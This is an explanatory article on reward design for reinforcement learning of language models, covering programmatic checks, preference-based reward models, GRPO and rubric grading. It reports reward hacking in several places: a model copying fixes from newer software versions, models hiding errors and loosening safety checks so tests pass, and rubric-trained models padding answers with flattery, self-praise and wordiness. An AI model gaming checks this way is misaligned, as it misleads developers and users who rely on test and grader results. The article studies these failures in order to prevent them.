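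Models can also cheat when programs check their answers. While training MiMo-V2.6 to fix bugs in published software, Xiaomi's developers found it downloading newer versions of the software and copying the fix. The tests correctly passed because the bug was gone, but the developers wanted the model to learn to repair the code itself. They removed leftover solutions from the training environments, restricted network access, and had another AI agent search for remaining ways to cheat until it found none. During training, they kept checking for cheating and gave confirmed cases zero reward. Those cases stayed below 2% of the model's attempts.

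Yu and colleagues measured how much a program's check helps their grading model. On ordinary answers, the model was about equally accurate with the program (95.0%) and without it (95.3%). Removing the program raised the false pass rate from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to deceive the model, and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a conclusion. These differences are modest, but a test on ordinary answers would not have shown them, and training can reinforce a false pass many times.

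They also hide the key from the model that extracts the value, and hide the image from both the extractor and the AI grader. Otherwise the grading model might supply the right answer when the response doesn't contain it. Removing these restrictions raised false passes on answers without a conclusion from 11.5% to 15.7%. In training, it therefore seems best to give the key to the program that makes the comparison, not to the model that reads the answer.

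### When people prefer different answers

On interpretation questions, developers often train a reward model on votes between pairs of answers. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the usual training loss, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer that won the vote, r₂ is the score of the answer that lost, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. If a share p of voters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by:

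ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60–40 split therefore gives a margin of ln 1.5, or 0.41, and a 90–10 split gives ln 9, or 2.20. A 60–40 split can arise in two very different situations, and the reward model gives A the same small lead in both. The answers may be nearly equal, so that everybody chose almost at random, or 60% of the lawyers may firmly believe the bakery should sign while 40% firmly believe it should negotiate.

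Training can then turn the small lead into near-unanimity. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, the ideal result under this penalty is to give them in the ratio:

e^(margin / β) to 1

With β = 1, the model would give A 60% of the time, matching the voters. With β = 0.1, it would give A about 98% of the time, so nearly every bakery owner would get the majority's advice.

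GRPO can remove even the difference between a narrow and a wide margin, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. If half the answers in a group recommend signing, half recommend negotiating, and nothing else affects their scores, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the margin is 0.41 (a 60–40 majority) or 2.20 (a 90–10 majority), so both majorities push the model equally hard.

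Zhang and colleagues argued in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from underspecified requests and different tastes in style. One response is to have the reward model predict both the average and the spread of people's ratings. For example, if everyone rates one answer 3 out of 5, while half rate another answer 1 and half rate it 5, both answers average 3, but the standard deviations are 0 and 2.

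A developer still has to decide how the spread of ratings should affect the reward. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the average would discourage divisive answers, but it would also favour a bland answer that everybody rates 3 over one that half the raters give 5 and half give 2. The divisive answer would score 3.5 − 0.75 = 2.75.

A grader could also give every defensible answer the same reward. If enough lawyers consider both signing and negotiating reasonable, either recommendation gets 1, and advising the owner to risk the whole bakery gets 0. GRPO then pushes the model away from the reckless advice without favoring either of the other two. The rewards have to be exactly equal, because if the rewards for eight good answers differ only by tiny random amounts, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into full-sized advantages.

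Similarity in wording to a single reference answer is a poor basis for this kind of reward. Liang and colleagues trained small models on open-ended requests such as "Explain how Venezuela raised its minimum wage". When the reward was word overlap with a reference answer, GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers below those of the original models. Rewards from a small model trained on ratings from 1 to 5 worked better. That model also saw the reference answer, so the problem was how the word-overlap reward used it.

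### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can't check the whole answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) described an early version, and several groups have developed the idea since. In the simplest form, the reward is the share of the available points that an AI grader awards.

For Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, one attraction is partial credit. A model that rarely gives a perfect answer learns little from a pass-or-fail reward, but a rubric can still distinguish a poor answer from a slightly better one. Separate criteria can also average out the grader's random mistakes. If criterion i is worth wᵢ points, the effective number of criteria is:

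(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For the warfarin rubric, whose criteria are worth 3, 3, 2 and 2 points, this is 100/26, or about 3.8. If the grader's errors on the four criteria are independent and equally large relative to each criterion's points, the variance of the error in the total is about a quarter of what it would be for a single criterion worth all 10 points. Errors that affect all the criteria don't average out, as Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge.

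In one study, researchers had a model write rubrics for about 100,000 questions based on scientific and technical documents, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the questions. The grader saw the source passage, but Llama didn't. After training, Llama earned 71.7% of the points on new questions and improved on four tests of maths and science reasoning. The reasoning tests compared it only with the original Llama, so they show that the training helped, but not whether it helped more than a simpler reward would have.

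Yu and colleagues did make such a comparison. On each of three sets of image questions, they trained one model with a reward for the final answer alone and another with a full rubric. Average scores on 15 tests were:

| Training questions | Before training | Final answer only | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 73.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 73.5 | 77.4 | 78.2 |

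The rubric added between 0.8 and 1.7 points. The reported scores for both methods come from whichever saved version of the model did best on these same tests, so they are probably somewhat inflated. Because the tests mostly check final answers, the gains suggest that rewarding intermediate steps helps a model get facts right, but they provide little evidence about the quality of its judgment.

The AI grader that applies the rubric needn't be expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used training tasks from HealthBench and PRBench and had three leading models score the results. Training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the grader produced, on average, 95% of the improvement achieved with the best available grader. On a sample from HealthBench, grading cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the researchers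 picked Gemma after seeing the results, so another developer couldn't count on choosing an inexpensive grader that works as well.

A grader's agreement with the leading models only roughly predicted its usefulness in training. GPT-oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. Very poor graders could do harm, and so could self-grading. Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before training when it graded its own answers, although it agreed with the leading models about as much as Gemma 4 26B did.

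### What models learn to do with a rubric

In the Plesner and Northcutt study, the leading models also used rubrics to score the trained models, so a model that had learned to collect points without giving better answers could have done well. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from Scale AI, describes this happening. Graders with a rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without one preferred the original. The trained model had improved mostly on criteria that checked whether an answer was complete or contained a particular item. Its factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined.

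Better graders reduced the problem when the training grader had awarded points that stronger graders would not have awarded, but they didn't solve it when the rubric left out important faults. On the warfarin question, for instance, a perfectly accurate grader would still give full marks to an answer that scattered the four required points among two pages of unrelated warnings.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts cheating under rubrics with cheating on checkable tasks, which mostly exploits explicit rules. Under rubrics, models tend towards flattery, self-praise and wordiness, which are harder to detect because a good answer may also be warm, confident or long.

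*How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with one reward from an AI grader and another for staying close to the reference's length. Without the length reward, Qwen3 8B scored 67.0 instead of 48.6, but its answers were 53% longer than the references instead of the same length. The researchers call this gaming. Some of the extra text may have supplied missing steps, but we can't tell how much from the grader's scores.

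### One reward or separate ones

Many answers raise both kinds of question, so a developer who grades the two separately must usually still combine the grades into one reward. Suppose an answer to the bakery owner gets 1 or 0 for the notice period and a score between 0 and 1 for the advice. The table shows the rewards three answers would get under four ways of combining these grades. Where a method uses weights, the notice period counts for 30%.

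| Way of combining | Right period, advice 0.9 | Right period, advice 0.4 | Wrong period, advice 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Full reward if the fact is right, otherwise the advice score | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average, but zero if an essential criterion fails | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

A weighted average lets good advice make up for a wrong fact. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses one to combine the final-answer score with the rubric score, but adds a veto for certain listed mistakes. Giving full reward for a right fact resembles the method in *BaseReward* (2025), and that method worked better than a rule or a reward model alone. The questions there had known answers, so the reward model may have helped by crediting right answers that the rule had rejected. On the bakery's question, this method would give no extra reward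 for better advice once the notice period was right.

Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero if an essential criterion fails. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi's developers multiply the test result by one score for the quality of the solution and another for how the model worked. Both methods give a persuasive answer no reward if it gets an essential fact wrong, but still distinguish between answers that get the facts right. However, they make false fails more harmful. If a checker rejects 14% of right answers, as the rule-based checkers in an earlier section did, then 14% of the best answers get no reward.

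Easily checked criteria can also dominate training, even if all criteria have equal weight, because GRPO responds to differences in reward between the answers in a group. Suppose that within a group, scores on the checkable criteria have a standard deviation of 0.4, while scores for judgment have a standard deviation of only 0.1 because the AI grader gives most answers similar marks. If the two vary independently and have equal weights, the checkable criteria account for 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.1²), or 94%, of the variance in the reward, so the model will learn almost entirely from them.

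A developer could stretch the judgment scores to the same range, but this would also stretch the grader's random errors. Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores within a group, partly because an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9 on a similarity measure. Stretching makes most sense when small differences in score reflect real differences between answers, as they do when a program counts mistakes.

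When Xiaomi's developers trained models on test results alone, the models increasingly hid errors and loosened safety checks in the code to get tests to pass. The models wrote smaller changes that were easier to maintain when an AI grader also ranked the passing solutions by quality. Whether a change passes the tests is a measurement question, and whether it is easy to maintain is largely an interpretation question, so rewarding only what was easy to check made other aspects of the code worse.

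Separate training is another way to keep one kind of task from crowding out the others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models, in fields such as maths and coding, and then teaching a single model to imitate the right specialist for each task. This replaced a stage that trained one model on mixed rewards, and the paper reports that it largely avoids the loss of performance that mixing often causes. But the specialists are divided by field, not by kind of question, so a specialist in contract advice would still have to get the notice period right and give proportionate advice in the same answer.

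Using agreement among several people as the reward would be impractical at this scale. Each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used 1,568 prompts with 16 answers each, so three human raters per answer would mean more than 75,000 ratings per step. People can instead write the rubrics, decide which answers are defensible, and rate answers to train a reward model. Since the model's answers change during training, people would also need to keep rating samples of its new answers and compare those ratings with the rewards.
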